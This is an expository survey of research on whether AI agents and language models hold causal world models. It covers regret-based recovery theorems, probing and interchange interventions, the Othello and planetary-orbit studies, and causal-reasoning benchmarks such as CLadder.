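Pressing the button takes one step and each try takes two, so a goal of depth 51 allows 25 tries. For an optimal agent, the bound is the standard deviation of the share of successes in 25 tries.

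| True probability P | Agent's success compared with the best | Largest error, depth 51 | Largest error, depth 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

An agent's choices must encode an accurate model even if it succeeds only a quarter as often as the best agent, as long as it keeps up that rate for deep enough goals. But the model can still be wrong about rare events. At depth 51, the possible error for an event with a probability of 0.01 is twice that probability, so the agent could act as if the event never happened. A good record of running a service is therefore weak evidence that an agent knows what causes rare outages.

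Agents that pursue only immediate results do not need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals all concern the next state, nobody can extract even a rough estimate of the transition probabilities from its choices. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, so it would restart rather than wait whether the chances of success were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. The result depends on how far ahead the goals reach, so it does not cover an agent that chooses one tool call at a time while pursuing a goal that takes many steps.

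They also tried the method on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. They trained these agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals, it fell at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that meet its assumptions.

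Even accurate transition probabilities are not a full causal model. Suppose each state of the web service records the traffic and the response speed in the same minute. We can infer from the agent's choices how adding servers now will change both a minute later, but not whether traffic affects response speed within the minute or the other way round, because the same transition probabilities fit either. An agent could therefore achieve every goal under the old load balancer and still fail under a new one. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one.

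### Random choices and average scores

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same agent may press A on one run and B on the next. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between A and B, and then carries out the tries, achieves the either-or goal half the time. That is at least half as often as the best possible agent, so its failure rate is never above one half, even though its choice contains no information about restarts. The guarantee is also weaker for random agents. At depth 51, with P = 0.5 and no failures, the bound is about 0.18 instead of 0.10.

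Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent must be able to achieve. Written as a formal goal, "at most 12 successes in 25 tries" is a choice among nearly 17 million sequences of successes and failures. The new proof only requires the agent to handle choices between two sequences, and the error shrinks faster as depth increases.

Nayebi replaces the worst case with an average. The agent may do badly on some goals as long as its regret is low on average over a set of either-or bets. Let w be the probability that it picks the worse side of a bet, and let the better side's chance of success be ½ + m. Measured as a share of the best possible result, its regret is

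$$w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

If the better side wins 75% of the time, an agent with a regret of 0.05 picks the worse side at most 7.5% of the time. If the better side wins only 51%, picking the worse side barely lowers the agent's success rate, so its choice is weak evidence of what it knows. Low average regret therefore gives a transition model that is approximately accurate on average over all the transitions. But part of the possible error depends on the average regret and doesn't shrink with more tries. An agent might understand nearly all of its tools but know nothing about one, which would barely raise its average regret.

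If we also assume that choosing an action has the same effect as setting it from outside, the recovered probabilities describe interventions. Nayebi proves that these probabilities do not, in general, determine counterfactuals, even if they are exactly right. For example, the two sets of dice rules for the web service give the same results for every action but differ on whether extra servers would have rescued a particular request. The exception is an environment without randomness, where knowing what each action does also determines what it would have done.

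### When the agent sees only part of its environment

An agent that sees only part of its environment has to rely on what it remembers. Nayebi asks it to bet on whether a certain result will follow a certain series of actions, given everything it has seen so far. A bet on success doesn't show whether the agent thinks the chance is 51% or 99%, and environments with different probabilities can call for the same bet every time. The solution is to let the agent choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with known odds. As the lottery's odds improve, the agent will at some point prefer it, and the odds at that point reveal the probability the agent assigns to the result. The lottery serves the same purpose as q did for the monitoring agent.

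Nayebi also proves that low regret requires memory. Suppose two histories end with the same queue length, but in one of them engineers replaced the load balancer an hour ago. If a bet wins 75% of the time after one history and the opposite bet wins 75% of the time after the other, an agent that cannot tell the histories apart must have an average regret of at least one third across the two. But if no bet depends on the load balancer, the agent can forget about it without increasing its regret.

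### Watching an agent in one environment

All these methods require the observer to see what the agent does under many interventions or for many goals. People who deploy an agent usually have a record of its behaviour in one environment and want to know what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how little an observer can infer from such a record. The paper assumes that the agent has a causal model, that the model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the first environment, and that the agent always makes the decision that is best according to the model.

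Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the data, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. The hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a set level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit all the data exactly. Under one, A would work for 20% of the new patients and B for 80%. Under the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. Nobody can tell from the data which model the AI has, or predict which treatment it will choose for the new patients.

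The record still limits the advantage that the AI could expect from B to between −0.4 and 0.8, rather than between −1 and 1. In other cases, the limits are narrow enough to rule out a decision. They are narrower if the new condition was already common in the data, or if the observer has also seen the AI in other environments where its model was correct. But if the AI learns only that some variable now behaves differently, and not how, the record does not rule anything out.

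Some of an agent's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, however long we observe it. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the person would have had the same result had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of an AI's behaviour is compatible with the AI believing that its decisions are perfectly fair in this sense, and also with beliefs that imply they are far from fair.

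This is consistent with the theorem about interventions, which two of the same researchers proved. A list of an agent's choices under every intervention would determine the causal structure of its environment, but a log from one deployment contains only a tiny part of that list.

### Do the theorems apply to language-model agents?

A language-model agent that maintains software violates several of the assumptions. It sees only the files and messages it opens. Other people change the system while it works, so the transition probabilities are not fixed. Some of its actions, such as deleting a database with no backup, are irreversible, so it cannot get from every state to every other. Nayebi relaxes the requirement that the agent see everything, but the other problems remain for methods that recover a complete transition model.

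Such an agent's regret is also hard to measure. Regret compares an agent with the best possible one, whereas a benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks has almost no regret if the other 30% are impossible, but a lot if a better agent could have completed them all. Outside simulations, testers often don't know enough about the environment to tell which is the case. None of the papers that prove these theorems bounds the regret of a language-model agent.

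A more basic difficulty is that an agent can succeed at many practical tasks by trying something, reading the error message and trying again. If it keeps restarting a frozen server until the server comes back, it doesn't matter whether restarts work 70% of the time or 30%. The either-or goals prevent this by requiring the agent to commit first. A high completion rate on tasks that allow retries is therefore poor evidence of the kind of competence the theorems describe.

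Agents are also rarely competent at everything. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that covers only affordances, which are actions that reliably have the intended result in a given state. For instance, a robot can pick up a block beside its hand, but not one across the room. If a deterministic agent plans well over long sequences of such actions, its choices encode an accurate model of those actions and perhaps of nothing else. This seems the most realistic of the theorems for an agent that handles its usual tools well and others badly.

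In the same paper, Khetarpal and colleagues prompted a pre-trained, text-only language model to predict the results of a simulated robot arm's actions, and used the predictions to search for a plan. When the search considered only actions that the language model had listed as possible, the arm finished a task with three blocks in five steps on average over four runs. When it considered every action, the arm did not finish within ten steps. The gain came from giving the search fewer actions to explore at each step, and the experiments did not recover a world model from an agent's choices, so the result does not show whether a competent language-model agent has one.

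The recovery experiments in this work used small simulated environments, and none used a language-model agent. A small-scale test on such an agent would not be difficult. A tester could describe the web service, tell the agent about interventions with increasing values of q, and record when it changed its guess. Nayebi suggests that the lottery method might suit frontier agents in open-ended settings, because a tester can apply it to one prediction at a time. Recovering a complete model would be much harder, because the number of transition probabilities grows quickly with the size of the environment. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. A service with 20 yes-or-no components has about a million states, and so more than a trillion transition probabilities for each action.

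Such a test could be useful even if nobody knew the agent's regret. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is true. A tester who knew the real system could then look for errors in the model. For example, if the monitoring agent changed its guess at q = 0.17 in heavy traffic, it would be acting as if the servers were on 60% of the time instead of 80%. But the tester has to assume that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently, which is part of what we wanted to find out.

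If a language-model agent met all the conditions, its policy, meaning what it would do for every goal and history, would determine a model of its environment, but the network need not contain that model. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The observer assembles the model from many separate choices, which the agent may never combine. In principle, the agent could have stored each choice separately, like the lookup table that lists a prediction for every intervention.

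*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents the theorem about goals as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. It also argues that research on language-model agents has concentrated almost entirely on how they choose actions, and it develops a separate language model to simulate the environments they work in. These positions are consistent, because today's agents may not be general enough for the theorem to apply. Even if they were, an agent cannot consult, before it acts, a model that exists only implicitly in its choices.

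Attempts to recover a causal model from an agent's behaviour can also miss a model that the agent has. An agent might understand its environment well but plan badly, and its poor choices would then hide what it knew. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this and note that methods that examine a network's internal activity may succeed in such cases.

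## Can a causal model be found inside the network?

An agent's choices may not reveal all its knowledge, so researchers can also look for it in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes from an input and passes to the next. Suppose the modelling agent's network reads the web service's logs and predicts the chance of a slow response. The network might encode the state of the service, such as whether traffic is heavy, and how that state changes, such as what extra servers do to response times. It might use either of these to make its prediction, or it might encode both and use neither. A causal model guides the agent only if the network encodes the state, encodes how it changes, and uses both. Most of the early evidence concerned only the state.

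### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations. To probe for traffic, they would record the activations as the network reads thousands of log extracts, label each extract as heavy or light traffic, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about traffic. But the logs contain that information too, so the probe has to be too simple to work out the traffic level itself.

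To show that a network uses the information it encodes, researchers have to change its activations, because even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) concerns networks that predict the next symbol in strings of nested brackets, where the right answer depends on how many brackets are still open. Using a probe, the researchers found a direction in the activations that tracks this number. When they removed that direction, accuracy fell to almost 0%. The network evidently needs something stored there, although removal alone doesn't show how the network uses it.

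Nor does a probe for the state show that the network has the right rule for how the state changes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set out two conditions for a faithful world model. Different states must have different encodings, and the network's prediction of the next encoding must match the encoding of what actually happens next. In the simplest case, the second condition is

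$$\hat f(h(s), a) = h(f(s, a)),$$

where h encodes a state s, f gives the next state after action a, and f̂ is the network's own rule for predicting the next encoding. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider left the encoding perfect and added noise to the rule. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, while the controller's performance got worse.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested three kinds of agent that learn an explicit rule of this sort, on three simple control tasks. Some agents earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. One of the three kinds, TD-MPC2, also learns directly which actions tend to lead to high rewards. When they removed that component and planned with the learned rule alone, the versions trained on camera images did much worse on two of the three tasks. None of these agents was a language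 model, but if a component designed to predict change can be wrong without harming performance, a language model's success is weak evidence that it has learned such a rule without being designed to.

### Swapping activations between two runs

An interchange intervention tests whether a network uses some of its activations the way a proposed causal model requires. Suppose researchers propose that the modelling agent's network computes the traffic from the logs, then combines it with the server setting to produce the probabilities in the web service's table. They think they know which activations store the traffic.

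1. They run the network on a base input that describes light traffic and no extra servers. It answers 0.2.
2. They run it on a source input that describes heavy traffic with extra servers. It answers 0.5, and they save the activations that are supposed to store the traffic.
3. They run the base input again, overwrite those activations with the saved ones, and let the network finish.
4. They make the same change in the proposed causal model, setting traffic to heavy and leaving the extra servers off. The model predicts 0.7.

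If the network now outputs 0.7, it has combined the traffic from one input with the servers from the other. It can't have copied this answer, because neither input produces it. An output of 0.2 would mean that the network doesn't use these activations, and 0.5 would mean that they carry more than the traffic, perhaps the final answer.

Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction. With two traffic levels and two server settings, there are 16 ways to pair a base with a source. If the swapped activations had no effect on the output, the network would still match the prediction in the eight pairs where the base and source have the same traffic. If the activations held the final answer, it would match in the eight pairs where they have the same servers. An accuracy of 50% would therefore not support the proposed model.

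Atticus Geiger and colleagues based this method on causal abstraction. A causal model is an abstraction of a network if researchers can translate the network's activations into the model's variables so that matching interventions have matching effects. This must hold for swaps of traffic, swaps of the server setting, and swaps of both together. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a variable is often spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train an "alignment map", which rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and then translate the result back into activations.

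*Latent Assembly* (Chen, Zhang and Feng, 2026) reports a swap of this kind in pretrained language models. One prompt contained a table of people and asked for the job of the first person, Alice. Another contained a different table and asked for the city of the second person, Bob. When Chen and colleagues copied an activation from the first run into the second, the model answered "Lima", Alice's city in the second table. The activation must have specified only which person to look up, because if it had also specified the job, the model would have answered with Alice's job from one of the tables. The swap worked every time in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B, and 83% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B.

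A network may respond correctly to an activation that researchers insert, even if it doesn't normally rely on that activation. To show this, Chen and colleagues built two networks that behaved identically. One took its answer from a certain variable, and the other from a duplicate of it. Changing the variable had the predicted effect in all 64 trials on the first network and in none on the second. They then swapped activations between pairs of prompts with different answers in Qwen and Gemma, but only within the small part they had identified. The answer switched 89% to 99% of the time. When they swapped everything else instead, it switched at most 0.6% of the time, so the models appear to use this part normally.

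### Othello

The best-known search for a world model inside a language model used Othello, a board game in which each move flips some of the opponent's pieces. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network based on GPT-2 to predict the next move from the list of moves so far. They gave it neither the rules nor a board, yet it reliably produced legal moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting question of whether the network kept track of the board or exploited superficial statistics.

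Probes recovered the full board from the network's activations. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these first probes were non-linear and so might have computed the board themselves. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes also worked if they described each piece as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and report up to 99% accuracy in relating the models' features to the board without supervision.

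The editing experiments show that the network uses the state of the board. There is less evidence that it has learned the rule for how the board changes. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues also found that the network encodes which pieces the latest move flips. But encoding which pieces flipped is different from having a rule that determines the flips on any board. A stricter test would be to edit the board, enter another move, and check that the flips follow from the edited position.

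Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such networks rely on the board when they learn something new. Their inductive bias probe tests how a network generalises, without reading its activations. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network a little further on 100 examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network relies on the board, it should give the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and should not systematically give different boards the same label.

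A transformer that predicted legal moves 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. It was worse at telling boards apart when they allowed the same legal moves (0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63). Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks track only enough of the board to predict which moves are legal.

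Their own results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. When they trained the same transformer to judge which colour had more pieces, its accuracy was 96%, compared with 75% for a transformer with no previous training on Othello. It had evidently learned something useful about the board from predicting moves. Most plausibly, the board is present in the activations and affects the choice of moves, but the network doesn't consistently use it when a new task provides little information.

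### Good orbits and nonsensical forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

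The predicted forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to the predictions for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when they applied it to the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbour method that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

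The comparison is fair because Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer the information it needed about the masses. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the transformer could not have learned the mass from orbits alone, but the training data also included two correct forces from each test system, which is enough to determine the masses' contribution. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better. The failure is therefore good evidence that a network can predict a system's behaviour without a reusable version of the law that produces it.

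They also ran a much smaller test on three large language models from mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the correct force for ten of them, and had to predict the other 440 values without being told that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and far stronger models have appeared since.

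*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it never fully did. Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each one received as input.

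| Positions the network could see | R² of probes for the force | R² of probes for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long history, the network fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only two positions, it had to calculate the force, as Newton would. The ellipse-fitting network predicted more accurately, so choosing by accuracy would have selected the network with less of the mechanism. An intervention should favour the two-position network. If a passing object knocked the planet off course, the old positions would make the ellipse-fitting network's predictions less accurate, while the two-position network would soon recover. Even the two-position network would fail if the sun's mass changed, because that mass was the same in all its training data. Liu and colleagues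 used only linear probes, which show that the networks encode these quantities but not that they use them.

### A hidden graph in the prompt

The Othello and orbit networks learned their worlds during training, but an agent in an unfamiliar system has to learn from what it reads while it works. Researchers study a simple version of this by arranging 16 unrelated words in a hidden graph and using a random walk through it as the prompt, so that each word is a neighbour of the one before. The language model has to continue with a valid neighbour. Park and colleagues (2025) found that after enough words, Llama-3.1-8B suddenly got much better at choosing valid neighbours, and its activations came to mirror the layout of the graph. Sceptics replied that the model could succeed by finding earlier occurrences of the current word and copying what followed.

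In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on the same model. They made 200 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one walk through a grid and one through a ring, both ending on the same word. They copied the activations at the last word from one run (the "clean" run) into the other (the "corrupted" run). Then they measured how far the model's preferences moved towards the clean graph, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete switch.

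| Layer | Move towards the clean graph | Preference score for links absent from the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | −2.8 |
| 26 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 2.0 |

The last column matters most, because copying from the corrupted prompt can't explain a preference for links that never appeared there. But those links did appear in the clean run. In a walk of 1,400 words through a graph with 24 links or fewer, each link comes up dozens of times, so the copied activations could have carried over a record of them. The effect is also strongest near the end of the network, where the activations are close to a finished answer. Something similar would happen in the web service example if swapping "traffic" made the network answer 0.5.

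A second experiment avoids some of these problems. Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged the difference between grid and ring activations over 1,000 prompts of each kind, then added it to the activations on new ring prompts. This moved the model 45% of the way to the grid, while random directions of the same size moved it 2%. Links absent from the prompt were much harder to influence. The researchers conclude that the model both infers the overall structure and copies local transitions, which fits the mixed results. But the graph records only which words appear next to each other. Its links have no direction, and nothing in the prompt shows what would happen if somebody changed one.

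### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Sutter and colleagues object that a successful interchange intervention may reveal more about the alignment map than about the network. They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof mainly assumes that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that suitable activations in each layer could produce any output. A complicated enough map can then read the whole input from the activations, compute the proposed variable itself, and choose replacement activations that lead to the desired answer.

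This is a serious problem for causal models. Suppose a network correctly answers questions about the web service's logs. Two graphs fit those logs, one with an arrow from traffic to servers and the other with the arrow reversed. With an unrestricted map, researchers could "find" either graph in the network.

Maps this powerful can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences with a missing name. For example, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and has to supply the name "Juana". They proposed an algorithm that first works out the order of the names, and trained non-linear maps to find it in the Pythia family of language models. Interchange accuracy reached 100% even in untrained models with random weights.

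One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but can't carry out much computation. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But a linear map will miss anything the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues also point out that nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map may be.

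Another reply is to test the map on inputs that differ from those used to train it. The non-linear maps passed ordinary tests on new sentences but failed when the new sentences also used new names. A map onto the network's own variable for the order of the names should have worked for any names. For the web service, researchers could train a map on prompts about traffic and servers, then test it on prompts about a supermarket with the same causal graph.

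Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, combine both replies in three language models with about 3 billion parameters each. Their prompts gave an object one colour in reality and another in some other context, such as a painting, a person's belief or a hypothetical ("If things were different, the cup would be green"). They trained a linear map to control which colour the model reported in one kind of context. The same map also worked in the other kinds, far better than randomly chosen directions did, and an overfitted map would be unlikely to transfer in this way. Counterfactual reasoning requires keeping a hypothetical value separate from the real one, but these prompts stated the hypothetical colour, so the models did not have to work out what would follow from a change.

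Even a well-tested match does not prove that the network runs the proposed algorithm, because several algorithms may fit the same network. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) suggest comparing networks without naming an algorithm. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks that implement each algorithm. Their similarity measure, based on the networks' activations, separated all six. In principle, researchers could build networks that use a known causal model and check whether a trained network resembles them.

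### Looking for causes

Most of these experiments concern a state or a step in a calculation. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) looked for a cause and its effects. They trained 45 tiny transformers of about 4,000 parameters each on groups of three symbols. One symbol shows the value of a parent variable, which is + or − with equal probability. The other two show its children, each of which copies the parent with a fixed probability. The symbols appear in random order, so their positions don't reveal which is the parent.

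Suppose each child copies the parent 80% of the time, and the first symbol shows that one child is +. The parent is then + with probability 0.8, and the other child is + with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the network's belief about the parent. When they pushed the activations along it, the predictions for the parent and the other child both moved, in nearly the proportion that Bayes's rule requires. If the network had memorised the two answers separately, we would not expect them to move together like this.

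The network has therefore learned how the parent and children are related, but not necessarily which causes which. Its computation runs from child to parent, opposite to the causal direction in the world. Mohammadpour and Franke accordingly distinguish causality within the model from the causality behind the data. They also acknowledge that the data could not have revealed the parent's exact causal role, because a chain from one child through the parent to the other is Markov equivalent to a fork from the parent to both children, and would produce the same symbols.

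*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) reports signs of causal direction in TabPFN v2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. The researchers generated tables from SCMs with known graphs and examined the attention weights, which control how much each column contributes when the network processes the column to be predicted. From the fourth of the network's 12 layers, a high weight reliably indicated that a column was a direct cause. Like a successful probe, this correlation doesn't show that the network treats causes differently from other useful predictors.

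Chen and colleagues looked for operations as well as states in large language models. They identified three on separate tasks: looking up a value, adding, and comparing. They then linked these operations so that Qwen2.5-14B could solve a new kind of problem, which required finding a sensor's reading, adding a correction and comparing the total with a threshold. The linked operations gave the right answer 81% of the time. When they substituted another sensor's reading, the answer changed as it should 99% of the time. One would expect separate mechanisms to keep working in new combinations, as these operations did. But the operations are steps in a calculation that the prompt describes, and Chen and colleagues connected them from outside the model.

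Researchers could use the web service to look for a causal arrow in a large model. They could describe the service fully and then add either "the logs show that extra servers are running" or "an engineer has just switched on the extra servers". Under the original load balancer, the chance of heavy traffic is 0.8 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, because switching on servers doesn't affect traffic. A network that treated the two sentences alike would have learned only the association. If it gave the right probability for both, researchers could search for the activations that distinguish them and swap those between runs. The network's estimate of heavy traffic should then move between 0.8 and 0.5, and its estimate of slow responses between 0.42 and 0.30. Under the new load balancer, where the arrow runs from servers to traffic, the same swap should change neither estimate.

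## Do correct answers to causal questions show reasoning or recall?

The easiest way to look for a causal model in a language model is to ask it causal questions. But language models are trained on many manuals, so a model that answers correctly may, like the manual agent, only be repeating what somebody else found out. Since 2023, researchers have written a series of question sets, most of them designed to rule out some way of scoring well without reasoning.

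### Causal parrots

Temperature falls as altitude rises. A scientist could establish this from measurements in many places, along with some reason to think that altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. The scientist could also just read it on Wikipedia. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models learn causal facts only by reading them.

"Causal Parrots" defines a "meta" SCM as one whose observational data answer questions about interventions in another SCM. In its example, a country's wealth affects both how much chocolate its people eat and how many Nobel prizes they win, but chocolate does not affect prizes. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate win many prizes, compared with a quarter of all countries. Making a country eat more chocolate would leave its chance of winning many prizes at a quarter. A reader could learn this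 from a text that describes the causal graph, but not from the chocolate and prize statistics alone.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the fact was in its training data and giving that answer reduced its training error. Proving this would require identifying the process that put causal facts into the text and showing that those facts were the best answers under the training objective. They consider both steps infeasible in practice, so they tested only whether models give the right answers.

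One of their tests gave a result that is hard to reconcile with the conjecture. The test described chains of causes among invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right and GPT-4 got all six. Because the things were invented, GPT-4 could not have recalled facts about them from an encyclopedia. A defender of the conjecture could say that GPT-4 had learned which causal sentences tend to follow which, so that "A causes B" and "B causes C" lead to "A causes C". But applying that pattern to new words is an inference, if a simple one. This leaves the question of how complicated the inferences can get.

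### Learning about experiments by reading

An older objection is that a model trained to predict text learns only from observations, and by the causal hierarchy theorem, observations alone do not determine the effects of interventions. Pearl once concluded that any such system could not get beyond the level of association.

The philosopher Justin Tiehen, in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, replies that the word "cause" is observable even if causes are not. A model can learn which answers usually follow a story about a firing squad, including answers about what would have happened if one soldier had not fired. Tiehen thinks such a model could pass a test of causal questions without grasping interventions at all, and he counts this against the test. Pearl told Dana Mackenzie in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023) that the restriction no longer holds, because "text may contain information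 on levels two and three". He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He said that anyone who asked it about inoculations instead of firing squads would have to coach it from scratch, even if the causal structure was the same.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, showed that a passive learner can acquire a strategy for discovering causal structure, as well as facts. They recorded an expert program working on systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal graph changed every time. The program first set each variable in turn to observe the effects, then used what it had found to make one variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a network to imitate these recordings, in which D never affected E, even indirectly. They then let the network choose its own actions on systems where setting D was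 the best way to raise E. It ran the experiments, discovered the new connection and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simple rules based on correlations or on the most successful earlier action.

Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text, played a game in which one hidden property of the objects (colour, shape or texture) determined the winning choice in each round. The prompt contained four worked examples covering two of the properties, and Chinchilla had to experiment to discover that the third now mattered. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations.

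Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. Their result shows that passive training can produce a general method for finding causes. But the network was trained on recordings of an expert who experimented properly, and it still had to intervene on each new system, because it could not have worked out the effect of D on E from its training data.

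### From familiar causes to nonsense words

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the names of two variables and asked which one causes the other. *Deep Causal Learning*, a survey from 2022 that has since been updated, reports that the models beat existing algorithms at this task. The language models also answered 92% of a set of counterfactual questions correctly. The comparison is uneven because the algorithms were given measurements, while the language models were given names. Guessing from names could help an agent working with an unfamiliar system, but a causal parrot, a model that only repeats causal claims from its training text, could do it too.

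Zhijing Jin and colleagues designed CLadder, also in 2023, so that general knowledge would not be enough. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes how a program picks a causal graph and a question from one of Pearl's three levels, computes the answer, and translates the result into English. Some versions use nonsense words or effects that contradict common sense. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used the same program to generate 9,866 new yes-or-no questions. These are some of the percentages correct:

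| | All questions | Average effect of an action | Collider bias | Counterfactuals without chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 55.5 | 74.9 | 55.6 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 71.0 | 98.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 99.6 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5 | 99.1 | 69.7 | 93.4 |
| Random forest | 86.8 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 48.6 |

The result in the last row is surprising because the random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees, saw only superficial features of each question, such as its length, the first two probabilities in it, and whether it contained the word "increase". For questions about the average effect of an action, comparing the first two probabilities nearly always gives the right answer. This shortcut would fail on a question about the web service that opened with the raw rates of 0.42 and 0.30, so CLadder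 can't contain many questions like that.

Clarke and colleagues deleted the background conditions and the causal graph from CLadder questions, and the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities instead, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about 0%. Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned such patterns from copies of the questions online.

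I'd expect some of this from a model that reasons well. Without the graph, a statistician would also compare the two rates, and a yes-or-no format leaves no way to say that the question can no longer be answered. Some answers also don't depend on the probabilities. If two variables share only a common effect, changing one cannot affect the other, whatever the numbers are. The "hard-working" test also seems to have used GPT-5.2 without reasoning. In that mode, the model got 75% on questions of that type, compared with 99% with reasoning.

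The collider bias results also count against the explanation that models learned the program's patterns. The right answer to those questions depends only on whether the question contains a "not", which is why the random forest got them all right. A model that had learned those patterns should have learned this one, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 30% of the collider bias questions wrong. On counterfactual questions that involve no chance, the forest did no better than guessing, while the two newest models scored above 93%. The forest's shortcuts can't explain those scores, though subtler ones might.

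Reciting facts is an even less likely explanation. GPT-5.5 did about as well on the new questions as on the published ones, and about as well on stories with nonsense words or implausible effects as on ordinary stories. These results also go against Pearl's prediction that a model would have to start from scratch with each new story.

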